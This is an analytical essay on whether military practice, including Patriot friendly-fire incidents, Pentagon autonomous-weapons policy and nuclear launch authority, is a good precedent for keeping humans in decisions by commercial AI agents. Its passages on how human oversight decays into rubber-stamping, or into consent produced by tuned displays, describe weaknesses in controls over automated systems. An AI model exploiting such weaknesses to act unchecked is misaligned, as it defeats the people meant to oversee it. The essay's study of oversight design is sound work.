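# Military command and commercial cost-cutting as reasons to keep or remove human decisions

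## What "keeping humans in control" means and which precedents are at issue

Human control over automated systems means that people keep certain decisions that a machine could make and carry out alone. An officer supervising a group of armed drones sees on a screen that they have classified a vehicle as an enemy target, but the drones will not fire until the officer authorises the strike. An insurance company has software that checks claims against the policy and calculates what to pay, and its managers must decide whether an employee has to approve each claim before the money goes out. In both cases, requiring approval means that a person must agree to a machine's recommendation before it is carried out and affects somebody else. But the officer's superiors will have to answer for the strike, so they have a reason to want someone they trust to make the decision, whereas each approval adds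 to the insurer's wage bill and delays payment.

Some writers treat military practice as a precedent for AI in business. They argue that armed forces kept people in decisions to use force even though they had much to gain from speed, so societies can also limit what AI systems in business do unsupervised. One objection is that commanders had their own reasons to keep those decisions, while firms have reasons to give theirs up. Weighing that objection requires a clear definition of "keeping humans in control", because people use the phrase for arrangements that leave humans with very different amounts of power.

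### In, on and out of the loop

The usual terms refer to a loop, the cycle in which a system takes in information, chooses an action and carries it out. With a human in the loop, the system takes each action only after a person approves it. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With the human out of the loop, the system acts and nobody can approve or stop the particular action. At the insurer, these would be an employee who approves every payment, a supervisor who watches payments go out and can block one, and a system that pays while nobody looks until the accounts close.

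The first two differ in what happens when the person does nothing. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026), a paper on the causal role of people in AI systems, treats the human in the loop as a necessary link in the decision and the human on the loop as an outside corrective to it. No claims are paid while a human approver is away, but all of them are paid while a supervisor is away. The paper finds both arrangements in European law that binds firms. It interprets the data protection rule against decisions "based solely on automated processing" as requiring a human in the loop, and the AI Act's demand for effective oversight of high-risk systems as requiring a human on the loop.

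American military categories correspond only loosely to these terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) equates "human out of the loop" with an autonomous weapon system, which can select and engage targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. "Human in the loop" is a poor fit for the Pentagon's semi-autonomous weapons, the corresponding category, because an operator may select a group of targets and leave the rest to the weapon. A reader who sees the term in a military document therefore cannot assume that someone approved each shot. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, which reconnaissance aircraft spotted twenty minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the swarm arrives, and it is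 uncertain whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, since a person approved an attack on the formation but not on each tank separately.

The middle category, a human on the loop, also has an unclear boundary, because no definition specifies how much time the operator must have to intervene. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) describes two hypothetical weapons that both choose their own targets within limits a person has set. The operator of Weapon A cannot override its choice. The operator of Weapon B can, but has very little time to do so. Weapon B formally has a human on the loop, but if its operator has less time than a person needs to understand what is on the screen, the two weapons behave alike.

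Writers on business systems sometimes add a fourth position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a person "over the loop" who sets objectives and reviews aggregate performance. This handles large volumes, but the reviewer learns late about harm to any one individual. For a single claim or strike, it is the same as having the human out of the loop.

### Decision authority and labour

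Decision authority is the recognised power to commit an organisation to an action, while labour is the work of preparing the action and carrying it out. The same person often has the authority and does the labour, which makes them easy to confuse, but an organisation can remove either and keep the other.

The officer in the opening example resembles an operator in CODE, an American programme to let one person supervise a group of drones. Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, lists three points where the operator exerts control: drawing a box around the area to search, confirming the target, and accepting the plan of attack. The drones fly, search and sort, while one person still makes the decisions. An insurer could copy this arrangement by dismissing most of the staff who collect documents and calculate payments while still requiring a manager to sign every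 claim.

It could also do the reverse and keep a room full of employees who decide nothing. This is nominal oversight, in which a person must approve decisions but lacks the time, information or power to change the outcome. In a statement quoted by Firlej and Taeihagh, the American delegation to the United Nations expert group on autonomous weapons said that an operator who presses a button by reflex to approve whatever strikes the system recommends exercises little, if any, judgment. Volume is one cause of nominal oversight. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, approval of each decision is the strongest and slowest form of control, but it degrades into rubber-stamping as the number of decisions rises.

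Davidovic describes a less obvious cause, which can apply even when the person has plenty of time. Developers test a weapon together with its operators. Suppose the operators keep distrusting a correct identification whenever the target is next to something that looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading detail from the display, the operators start to agree with the machine, and accuracy goes up. Each such change may be an improvement, but after enough of them the developers have tuned the display to produce the operator's consent, and it is hard to say what that consent adds. This is a thought experiment without measurements, but it isn't specific to weapons, since a screen for reviewing claims goes through the same kind of testing.

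Organizations can have legal reasons to keep a person who decides nothing. *Humanwashing* (2026) points to a regulation that exempted systems in which a human played a role, and so gave developers an incentive to say a system had a human in the loop without saying what the human did.

For these reasons, staff numbers are poor evidence of human control. An insurer may cut its claims department by half without taking any decisions away from people. Another may advertise its human reviewers even though they no longer decide anything.

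People can also decide by setting a rule instead of judging each case. A manager who orders the system to pay all claims below a certain sum has made one human decision that covers thousands of payments. Participants in the weapons debate disagree about whether such a rule keeps the decision with a human. Davidovic doubts that there is a significant moral difference between an officer who picks one target and an officer who draws a box and defines the targets inside it, provided the information is equally good. The advocates of "meaningful human control" whom she criticises do see a difference, and do not want a machine ever to pick out human targets. Either way, a comparison between armies and firms has to apply the same standard to both. If a standing rule counts as a human decision, practically every firm keeps human decisions, and the officer and the insurer no longer differ in this respect.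 Under a standard that counts only case-by-case approval, much military practice fails too.

### AI agents and limits on their autonomy

An AI agent is an AI system that takes sequences of actions with tools or accounts to reach a goal set by a user. For example, an agent handling an insurance claim might open the claim file, write to the garage for an invoice, query the policy database and order the bank transfer. A chatbot that only explains an insurance policy is not an agent in this sense.

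The firm can limit the autonomy of such a system in three ways. It can require a person's approval before certain actions, such as transfers above a given sum. It can restrict permissions, so that the agent may read the customer database but not alter it, or pay out only from an account with a low balance. And it can make sure that someone can stop the agent while it runs.

A firm can make an agent safer by narrowing its permissions and still have no human in the loop. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and uses a separate term, agency, for the range of actions the agent can take. An agent that has only a calculator but runs unwatched in the background all day has low agency and high autonomy, while one that has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback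 has high agency and low autonomy. In everyday usage, narrow permissions and required user involvement both count as limits on autonomy. This broader sense is the useful one for a comparison with weapons, because commanders also restrict both what a system may attack and who must approve the attack.

Feng and colleagues distinguish five roles for the user: an operator plans and calls on the agent for help; a collaborator shares the work; a consultant gives advice while the agent leads; an approver consents to particular actions; and an observer only monitors. The approver is roughly a human in the loop, and an observer who can halt the agent is roughly a human on the loop. But the framework allows the user to be an AI system, so an agent that seeks approval from another agent can rank low on autonomy with no person involved.

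Human approval of every action an AI agent takes is possible but unrealistic, because few firms would want an agent that paused at every step. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* overstates the problem when it calls such approval "impossible by construction" for an agent that plans and acts across a long task. The practical question is which actions need approval, and the Pentagon has answered it for software development. Guidance from its chief information officer, reported in MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, requires a person to review and approve AI-generated changes to security-critical or safety-critical functions. Other AI-generated code goes through much the same review and testing as code that people write.

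The idea that a person should approve consequential actions comes partly from the military. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces the role of the human in the loop in today's agents to three fields: aviation, where the person prevents unintended harm; machine learning, where the person's responses help to train the model; and autonomous weapons, where the person authorises consequential actions. The weapons precedent already influences how designers think about agents, whether or not it is a good argument.

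All of these limits differ from a decision not to build more capable systems. A very capable agent may have to consult its user before each step, while a weak one may run for weeks unwatched. Autonomy is easily confused with capability, partly because most evaluations of autonomy rely on benchmarks of capability, according to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of the field. Anduril's Altius drones, for example, can by some accounts execute an entire mission unaided, but the operator makes the final call on whether to attack, according to Just Security's account of a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive. The armed forces that use the drones reportedly choose not to let them act alone. The precedents at issue are restraints of this kind, on the use of a capability that exists or soon could.

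### The two precedents and the argument

The first precedent is human authority over nuclear launch. A person gives the order to fire, and in the United States that person is the president. The second is American policy on autonomous weapons, set out in Department of Defense Directive 3000.09. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but need not provide for a person to approve each engagement. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and a review every year after that. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the directive had never had a fixed revision cycle before.

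The objection gets some of its appeal from a contrast between military and civilian policy. In its directive on weapons, the Department of Defense required human judgment. Firlej and Taeihagh compare this with guidance on automated vehicles in which the Department of Transportation announced that federal rules would "no longer assume" a human driver. Removing the driver was much of the purpose of those vehicles. However, the objection is about firms, and a regulator's guidance is only indirect evidence of what firms want.

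1. Armed forces have kept people in decisions to use force, above all in decisions to launch nuclear weapons.
2. They did so partly for motives of their own, such as commanders' wish to control what their forces do.
3. Firms that deploy AI agents lack those motives, and they gain from the opposite course, because human decisions cost money and time.
4. The military record is therefore a weaker precedent for limits on commercial AI agents than it first appears.

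Evidence against premise 1 would include weapons in service that choose and attack targets with no person able to intervene. It would also include orders that let subordinates fire under conditions agreed in advance, if the claim is that the highest authority kept the decision for itself. Records of operators approving everything the machine proposed would count too, since those are human decisions in name only. Some of the relevant evidence is not public. Firlej and Taeihagh point out that certain rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when they may fire, are classified.

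Premise 2 would be weakened if archives showed that commanders tried to hand decisions to machines and were held back by politicians or public opinion. It would also be weakened if commanders kept people in the decision only because the machines were not good enough. Just Security's essay gives some support to this second possibility, because it traces many restraints to technical weaknesses such as hacking and unintended engagements. The best test is cases in which the machines improved and commanders had to choose again. The word "partly" makes the premise hard to refute outright, since one general's memorandum could satisfy it. A stricter version would claim that the motives changed what armed forces did, so that forces without those motives behaved differently.

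Premise 3 makes separate claims about firms' motives and about what they gain by removing approvals. Firms may have motives like a commander's. For example, a company might keep an approval step that no law requires because a wrong payment or a deleted database would be expensive. The claim about gain would fail if firms that removed approvals lost more through errors than they saved, or if they later put people back. Only changes in decision authority are relevant to either claim, so an insurer's dismissal of claims staff does not by itself show that it has removed a human decision.

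The step to 4 could fail even if all three premises held, because it assumes that the precedent depends on the motives behind it. If military rules kept people in the decision even when commanders would gladly have removed them, then rules can work without a willing organisation, and a law could keep people in firms' decisions without the self-interest that armies had. If the rules failed as soon as commanders' interests changed, the objection is stronger. The precedent depends heavily on motive when used to predict that firms will restrain their own agents, but far less when used to show that a large organisation can run fast and dangerous machines and still make them wait for a person.

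## Why commanders want control, predictability and someone to answer for the result

Commanders have three reasons of their own to keep people in decisions to use force. They want force to serve a plan, they want to know in advance what a weapon will do, and they want someone to answer for the result. Each leads to rules that leave a decision to a person, though often that person decides the limits of an attack rather than each shot.

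These reasons compete with the strong appeal of autonomous weapons. In *Autonomous weapons systems*, a chapter on the law of such weapons, Corn (2016) expects military leaders to strongly want any technology that achieves their objectives at little risk to their own troops. He also thinks some may hesitate when the machine would replace human judgment about whom to attack. Whether commanders keep a decision should therefore depend on how much control, predictability and accountability they would lose by giving it up.

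### Control

Suppose a brigade plans to cross a river at dawn, and its guns must stay silent until then to keep the location secret. At three in the morning, an autonomous battery detects an enemy convoy and destroys it. The target is lawful and the shooting accurate, but the enemy now knows where the brigade is. An officer who approves attacks can weigh each one against the plan. The battery could do so only if its instructions included the plan and every later change to it.

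The harm is greater when an unplanned attack starts or widens a war. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* calls the worst case a "flash war", by analogy with the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. In that crash, an automated stock trade interacted with high-frequency trading programs, and the Dow Jones index lost nearly a tenth of its value in minutes. Regulators then introduced circuit breakers that halt trading when prices plunge, and the essay proposes that people act as circuit breakers for weapons. The analogy is imperfect because an officer can halt only one side's weapons, whereas a regulator can halt trading for everybody.

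So a commander needs to be able to set when and where a weapon may attack, and preferably to stop it when the plan changes. *Command Responsibility* (Miller, 2021), an article by a US Army lawyer, treats limits on time and place as the minimum. Miller imagines an autonomous anti-tank weapon that mistakes other vehicles for tanks slightly more often than a person would. The weapon picks each tank, but its commander decides where and when it attacks. She can confine it to stretches of road far from any town, at hours when few civilians drive, and put up roadblocks as well. In the towns she uses helicopters, because their pilots are better at telling fighters from residents.

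Existing weapons fit this pattern. No person decides when an anti-personnel mine explodes, and according to Corn many military leaders think its benefits are too small to justify the danger to civilians and their own troops. Like the mine, the Phalanx gun, which shoots down missiles aimed at warships, cannot tell friend from foe. Navies accept it because hardly anything except an attacking missile flies low and fast towards a warship at sea, so they can largely predict what the gun will fire at.

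However, the wish for control is not always a reason to keep human decisions. Soldiers misunderstand orders, panic and sometimes disobey, so a weapon that reliably stayed inside its assigned area could be easier to direct than an infantry company. Human approval also depends on a radio link, which the enemy can jam. Miller would let the commander decide beforehand whether a weapon that loses contact carries on or stops, depending on the danger to civilians. The wish for control better explains why commanders want tight limits on a weapon than why they would want to approve every shot.

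### Predictability and the Patriot shootdowns

A commander can direct a weapon only if she can predict what it will do. Testing covers the situations testers thought of, and an enemy tries to create others. The American Patriot air defence system failed in two such situations during the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

In semi-automatic mode, Patriot fires only if an operator authorises the shot. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an engineering psychologist who has worked on Army air defence for more than 35 years, traces the logic of the automatic mode to Safeguard, a system built to fight the first salvo of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works much lower down, in crowded airspace where a radar track may be a friendly aircraft. When the Army fielded Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

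In the 1991 Gulf War, Patriot crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds because ballistic missiles arrive too fast for people to handle each step. The Army came out of the war with great confidence in the mode. Hawley warned against relying on it in a 1992 paper, but the Army went on to reduce its crews' training and experience. Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) quotes the Army's admission in a briefing that Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for twelve years, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had atrophied.

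In the early hours of 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot computer matched its flight path to the profile of an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) explains that the criteria were very broad because they were based on the many types of such missiles available worldwide, not on the known threat from Iraq. The operators saw a symbol for a missile coming straight at them. They sent an electronic query asking the aircraft to identify itself and got no reply, most likely because the power supply to the Tornado's equipment had failed without a warning in the cockpit. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the operators lacked the wider picture of the airspace.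 They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, as the rules on self-defence allowed, killing both members of the Tornado's crew.

The operators made the decision to engage, though nearly everything on the screen indicated that they should. If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and according to FlightGlobal they were newly trained and monitoring up to 50 tracks.

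Commanders then wanted a second look before each launch. They left the batteries in automatic mode but had crews keep the launchers on standby, so that no missile could launch until someone returned a launcher to ready. Later in the invasion, electromagnetic interference produced a false track that the system reported as a ballistic missile, and the tactical director at battalion level ordered the launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the director meant only to prepare for a launch and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired. The missile's seeker found a US Navy F-18 instead of a ballistic missile, and the pilot died.

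The Air Force, which has operational control of Patriot units, responded by withdrawing their authority to fire, even in self-defence. Crews often have no time to ask permission before a ballistic missile lands, so in Hawley's judgment this took Patriot out of the fight. Commanders gave up protection to avoid another unforeseen launch, which is good evidence that predictability matters to them. The restriction did little harm because no more Iraqi ballistic missiles came, so the episode doesn't show whether it would have survived a heavy attack. The Air Force still held the authority to fire in 2017.

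The Army added further checks on decisions to fire and taught crews to question the system's classifications. It did not lengthen training by much, and Hawley reports that similar incidents still occurred in later tests, especially when events departed from the script. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, also recommended more control by operators. It described an operating protocol that was largely automatic and suited to heavy missile attacks, in a war with 9 engagements of enemy ballistic missiles and some 41,000 flights by friendly aircraft. American Patriot units fired on only eleven occasions, and two of those were at their own side. A commander deciding whether to trust the next launch should care about that rate rather than the rate of shootdowns per friendly flight, which was roughly one in 20,000.

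Automation may also change how errors are distributed. Scharre, who had helped write Pentagon policy on autonomous systems, argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016, quoted in Gizmodo) that an autonomous weapon could in the extreme case keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, and that other weapons of the same type could fail in the same way at the same time. Suppose that a hundred gunners and a hundred copies of a program each misidentify one vehicle in a thousand. The gunners' mistakes are scattered over months, but the program's may all happen on the day the enemy finds a disguise that no tester thought of. The average error rate is the same, but the program's errors would worry a commander more because an army can absorb scattered mistakes and might lose a battalion to simultaneous ones.

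The Patriot cases are weak evidence for this fear, because the two shootdowns had different causes and neither set off a series of launches. Defense One points out that the operators were beside the system and could have disabled it, which might not be possible with a distant weapon. People can share a flaw too. The crews had all learned to trust the computer, and the Army's air defence chief complained of "unwarranted trust in automation", as Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* reports. *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Washington research centre CSET, compares Patriot with the Navy's Aegis and concludes that organisations can use the same technology in very different ways, so a weapon's predictability depends partly on the doctrine and training around it.

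Newer systems are harder to predict in one respect. Engineers wrote out Patriot's criteria, so investigators could later see that the criteria were too broad. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), an advocacy report, stresses that today's machine-learning systems get their rules from training, and that in conditions the training data did not cover, their performance degrades unpredictably and without warning.

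### Accountability

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, commanders can be criminally liable for crimes their subordinates commit. According to Miller, a commander is liable if she knew, or should have known, that something was wrong and did not do what she reasonably could to prevent the crimes, report them and punish those responsible. Ignorance is not always a defence, because commanders have a duty to seek out information that is reasonably available. The doctrine applies at every level, up to the civilian leadership, but it does not require commanders to control each shot.

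A commander in this position has good reason to train her forces, limit what they may attack and investigate what goes wrong. She also has reason to want subordinates who can explain their actions and have something to lose. Her professional responsibility extends well beyond criminal law. Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, recalls leading an Army Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all indicated that enemy fighters were closing in, and he authorised his men to fire. They fired on the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. He immediately told his commander that he had made the decision and was responsible for it.

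An army cannot discipline a machine as it disciplines a soldier. Punishment works on people because they foresee it and because others learn from the example. An army can rewrite a weapon's software or withdraw the weapon, and new software may prevent a repeat of a mistake more reliably than a court martial would. But neither step gives anyone a reason to take more care before the first mistake unless someone stands to lose by it.

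Even the commander may escape liability for that first mistake. If she used a tested weapon as its designers intended, within reasonable limits, and it did something nobody could foresee, she had no reason to know. Miller accepts this and thinks it no worse than a guided bomb going astray. After the first failure she must investigate, and if she carries on as before, she can no longer call the next one unforeseeable. This works well for a recurring fault but less well if each failure of a trained model is new in kind, because each is then a first failure. Miller answers that investigators must be able to find out why the system acted as it did. If they cannot, commanders will probably have to restrict the weapon sharply or stop using it.

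An institution that only wants someone to blame can be satisfied with an operator who is held responsible but doesn't make the decisions. After the F-18 shootdown, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, who had not terminated the engagement after launch. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. Air defence systems had for years required "positive human control", which in his experience could mean little more than "a warm body at the system's control station".

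A 2026 article on The Cove, a professional website for Australian soldiers, shows how hard it can be to answer for a machine's advice. It describes an officer who has ninety seconds to decide on a strike that an ally's AI model recommends, thirty of which go to the legal adviser. The officer is responsible for the decision but did not build or review the model and cannot fully audit it. The article proposes procedures to make that responsibility real, though they would take time the officer lacks. They include a second officer's approval above a set level of risk and a script in which the lawyer asks whether the target is lawful on evidence independent of the AI.

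### What Directive 3000.09 requires

All three motives appear in the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons. The U.S. Department of Defense issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and replaced it with a revision of the same title in 2023. The White House ordered a further update in 2026. Both versions use the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" without defining "appropriate", so the level can vary with the weapon and the situation.

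US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 supports commanders' control by requiring a weapon to complete its attacks within a time that matches the commander's intentions, and otherwise to break off or seek an operator's input. The 2023 version adds a geographic limit. For predictability, the directive requires realistic testing against an enemy who adapts, and the stated purpose of the 2012 version was to reduce failures that could lead to unintended engagements. For accountability, everyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon must do so with appropriate care and in line with the law of war.

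Three senior officials must also approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. In the first review, the officials examine the design and test plans. In the second, they check whether the tests succeeded, whether operators are adequately trained and can understand the controls, and whether a full legal review is complete. Under the 2023 version, a weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, missions, targets or operating environment take it outside the earlier approval.

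Some weapons skip the senior review, and the deputy secretary of defence can waive it when the need is urgent. The two versions differ on these points:

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive weapons exempt from senior review | Supervised weapons that protect crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or massed attack, provided they do not select people as targets | Much the same, for attacks on equipment only, plus weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles and vessels |
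| Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed craft that lose contact | Must not select new targets by themselves | No equivalent sentence |
| Urgent waiver | Cannot cover the legal review | No such exception, though a separate paragraph still requires legal reviews |

The 2023 version drops the sentence that prohibited weapons designed to choose their own targets once the link fails, but the omission matters less than it may seem. Such a weapon has an autonomous mode, so it no longer qualifies for the semi-autonomous exemption and would normally go to the senior officials for review.

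Neither version bans autonomous weapons. The directive sets out how to get approval for weapons that need no human involvement once someone has activated them, so it is looser than Corn's description of the policy as "requiring some human involvement in the targeting loop". The exclusion of human targets applies only to the exempt defensive weapons. A weapon that selected people as targets would need approval from senior officials, and the directive does not forbid them to give it. In the 2023 version, minimising failures means reducing them to acceptable levels while still accomplishing the mission, and does not mean never engaging. That version does not cover mines or cyber operations.

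The Cove's article compares the American standard with Britain's "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principle that "clear human responsibility shall apply", and finds that all three rest on the same law of war. None of the three requires a person to approve each attack. As evidence of commanders' motives, the directive therefore supports only the modest claim that the Pentagon wants senior people to decide which weapons may act alone, and commanders to decide where and for how long, and is willing to let a machine select the target within those limits.

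### Delegation under mission command

Under mission command, a commander tells subordinates what to achieve and why, and lets them decide how. A lieutenant ordered to take a village may choose the route, timing and targets without asking. If commanders give this much freedom to people they cannot watch, one might doubt that they care about control as much as they claim, or wonder why they would withhold the same freedom from a capable machine.

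The usual reply is that commanders delegate to people who can answer for the result. Corn expands on this reply. He calls soldiers autonomous weapon systems, because they use their own judgment in battle and no training can guarantee what they will do. Armies accept the risk because soldiers act under responsible command. Basic training teaches them to obey, including orders to hold their fire, and their unit then continues the training under a commander who sets an example and a tone. Corn compares an autonomous weapon to a replacement soldier who joins a unit straight from basic training and goes directly into combat. Even that soldier begins to absorb the unit's habits on the first day, whereas the commander has to take the weapon's judgment largely on faith.

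This explains the difference in treatment, but more by confidence than by punishment. Corn concludes that armies could field autonomous weapons once testing shows that they follow the law at least as well as the best-trained soldier. The job of ensuring lawful conduct would then move from the field commander to the people who design, test and buy the weapon. If that is right, mission command gives commanders a reason to wait for better machines but not to reject them permanently.

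Accountability adds something that testing cannot. When a lieutenant makes a bad decision, the lieutenant, the company commander and the colonel can each explain what they knew and why they acted. If a weapon selected the target, the nearest person who can answer for a mistake is whoever released it, and that person may know little about why it selected that target. The commander is still responsible, but one fewer person has seen the situation and made a judgment about it.

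### Whether control is a cover for jobs and status

Officers also have a personal interest in keeping these decisions. Defense One describes expertise in decisions about the use of force as the core of the military profession, and warns that autonomous weapons would pass part of it to engineers and programmers. An officer who launched such a weapon would be like a passenger in a car without a steering wheel, who can choose whether to get in but is then "along for the ride". Air force leaders who are pilots have a similar reason to find fault with uncrewed aircraft. When officers argue for human control, they might therefore be using a respectable argument to defend their jobs and status.

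Officers who were defending their profession would resist automation wherever it replaced them, however well it worked, while officers who cared about control and predictability would accept it where the machine's behaviour is easy to foresee. Phalanx and the directive's exemptions for defensive weapons fit the second explanation. So does the Army's record with Patriot after 1991, when it embraced the automatic mode and cut its crews' training. That record reflects poorly on the Army, but it counts against the idea that soldiers always cling to their own role.

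Other evidence fits both explanations. Ramos accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace, but opposes them in close combat on the ground. He argues that a street full of rubble and civilians is much harder to interpret than the sky. That is plausible, and the Tornado's crew died even in the sky. But Ramos is also an infantry officer, and he would let machines take over the jobs of pilots and sailors while keeping infantry jobs for people. The Air Force's decision after the shootdowns is similarly ambiguous, because it protected aircrews from a dangerous system and also gave the Air Force authority over an Army weapon.

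If officers kept people in decisions to protect their own status, the armed forces would still have acted for motives of their own, but the precedent would depend on whether the people whose judgment a machine would replace can influence the choice. In an army, those officers belong to the same profession as the generals who advise on the rules, though two of the three reviewers in each round of the directive's review are civilians and only the third is a senior officer. In an insurance company, the claims staff whose judgment the software would replace usually have no say in whether managers install it.

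## Nuclear launch: who insisted on a human decision

Nuclear launch is the strongest military precedent for keeping a decision with a person. American presidents have long held the formal power to order a launch, perhaps because officers wanted it that way or perhaps because civilians insisted. In the 1950s and 1960s, the officers in charge of the weapons repeatedly asked for less central control. They wanted a person to decide, and wanted it to be an officer if nobody could reach the president.

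### The always/never problem

Feaver (2017) describes an "always/never dilemma" in his testimony to a Senate committee, *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*. The country must always be able to launch on a legitimate order, even after a devastating surprise attack, because an enemy who thought a first strike could disable the arsenal would have a strong reason to try one. But nobody must ever use a weapon by accident or without authority, since even one explosion could start an escalation that nobody can stop.

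The two aims call for opposite command arrangements. Suppose a missile base can fire only after it receives a code from Washington. Nobody at the base can start a war, but an enemy who destroys Washington also disarms the base. If the base keeps the code in its own safe, it can still fire after Washington is destroyed, but its crew could also fire in peacetime without an order. An essay in War on the Rocks describes nuclear states moving back and forth between "delegative" arrangements, which favour always, and "assertive" ones, which favour never.

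In *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, Feaver and Geers add a third aim, civilian control, which is much stricter for nuclear weapons than for others. This differs from preventing unauthorised use, because a general who fires under valid standing orders while the president is out of reach has authority to do so, even though no civilian has decided to use nuclear weapons at that moment.

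A machine could in principle serve the first aim very well. Feaver points out that for decades engineers could have built a launch sequence with no people in it, and he says that every generation of strategic leaders has thought this extremely foolhardy. He reasons that people bring their own risks but can also catch mistakes. He doesn't separate civilian leaders from military ones here, though the two groups disagreed about which people should decide.

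### Civilian custody and predelegation

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 first put nuclear weapons in the custody of a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, and in 1948 President Truman turned down a military request to take them over. This arrangement guarded against unauthorized use but made the weapons less certain to be ready when ordered, because the armed forces had to collect them from another agency first. As the Soviet arsenal grew, presidents moved more and more weapons to military bases, and custody no longer guaranteed civilian control.

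Then, in May 1957, President Eisenhower authorised the armed forces to use nuclear weapons in specified circumstances when there was clearly no time for the president or his stand-in to decide. Such advance permission to use a weapon without asking again is called predelegation. Eisenhower wrote parts of the instructions himself and later asked his defence secretary to brief the commanders so that they would all interpret them the same way. According to Feaver and Geers, up to seven senior commanders held authority to launch at some point between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations.

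In 1950 General Curtis LeMay, who ran the Strategic Air Command (SAC), the Air Force's nuclear strike force, argued that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. This went well beyond retaliation, since he was proposing to start a nuclear war on his own reading of the intelligence. According to the National Security Archive (2019), other top commanders also wanted the option of striking first if Washington learned of an imminent attack. The first national war plan, which Eisenhower approved in 1960, included that option.

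Eisenhower accepted predelegation reluctantly. At a 1958 meeting about nuclear air defence missiles, he cited the military theorist Clausewitz on war as a political act and said that civil authorities would naturally seek control. These missiles were the easiest case for predelegation because they would be useful for only a few minutes and would explode mostly over the United States and Canada, where mistaken use was less likely to start a wider war than a strike on Soviet territory.

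President Kennedy's advisers wanted to end the arrangement. They thought it would eventually lead to an unauthorised launch, according to *Mad Fiction*, Blair's (2014) review of Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents. Kennedy worried that overruling a revered general such as Eisenhower would hurt his standing at the Pentagon, so he neither issued new letters nor revoked the old ones. General Thomas Power, who succeeded LeMay at SAC and commanded the strategic forces during the Cuban Missile Crisis, had no doubt that he could send the launch order if he lost contact with the president. CSIS's *Nuclear Command and Civilian Control* treats such concessions to military expertise as the weak point of a system that relies on presidential authority to keep civilians in charge.

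Some of these permissions were very broad. A plan in force in 1968 allowed a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China if the president was dead or missing, regardless of which country had attacked. President Johnson's advisers recommended allowing a response against only one of the two, and keeping the response to a conventional attack non-nuclear. The government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the permissions in 1976. Whether any remain is secret.

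Predelegation can be defended as a form of civilian control. Feaver and Geers point out that the president sets the conditions and can take the decision back once communications return, whereas the legal line of succession might run through a dozen dead or unreachable politicians. But the commander must already have everything needed to issue a valid order, and so can also issue an invalid one that looks valid to the crews. The arrangement therefore depends on the commander's integrity.

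### Coded locks and who resisted them

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon inert until somebody enters the right number. The first versions were simple electromechanical switches in some warheads and combination locks over the arming plug socket on certain bombs.

Members of Congress were the first to press for locks, and they worried more about allies than about American officers. In 1960, members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured NATO bases in Europe, where American law required the United States to keep possession of its nuclear weapons. On one runway they found a loaded aircraft with a foreign pilot in the cockpit, and the only sign of American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser stopped sending weapons to NATO allies until plans for locks were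 under way.

In June 1962 Kennedy went further and ordered locks for all nuclear weapons in NATO commands, including those of American forces. The White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962) contains the order and a supporting memo by his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. Wiesner listed four possible aims: stopping a psychotic individual, meeting the legal requirements of American control, preventing unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces" in a crisis or in combat, and making seized weapons useless. The third aim is clear evidence that the White House distrusted its own commanders, though it had other worries.

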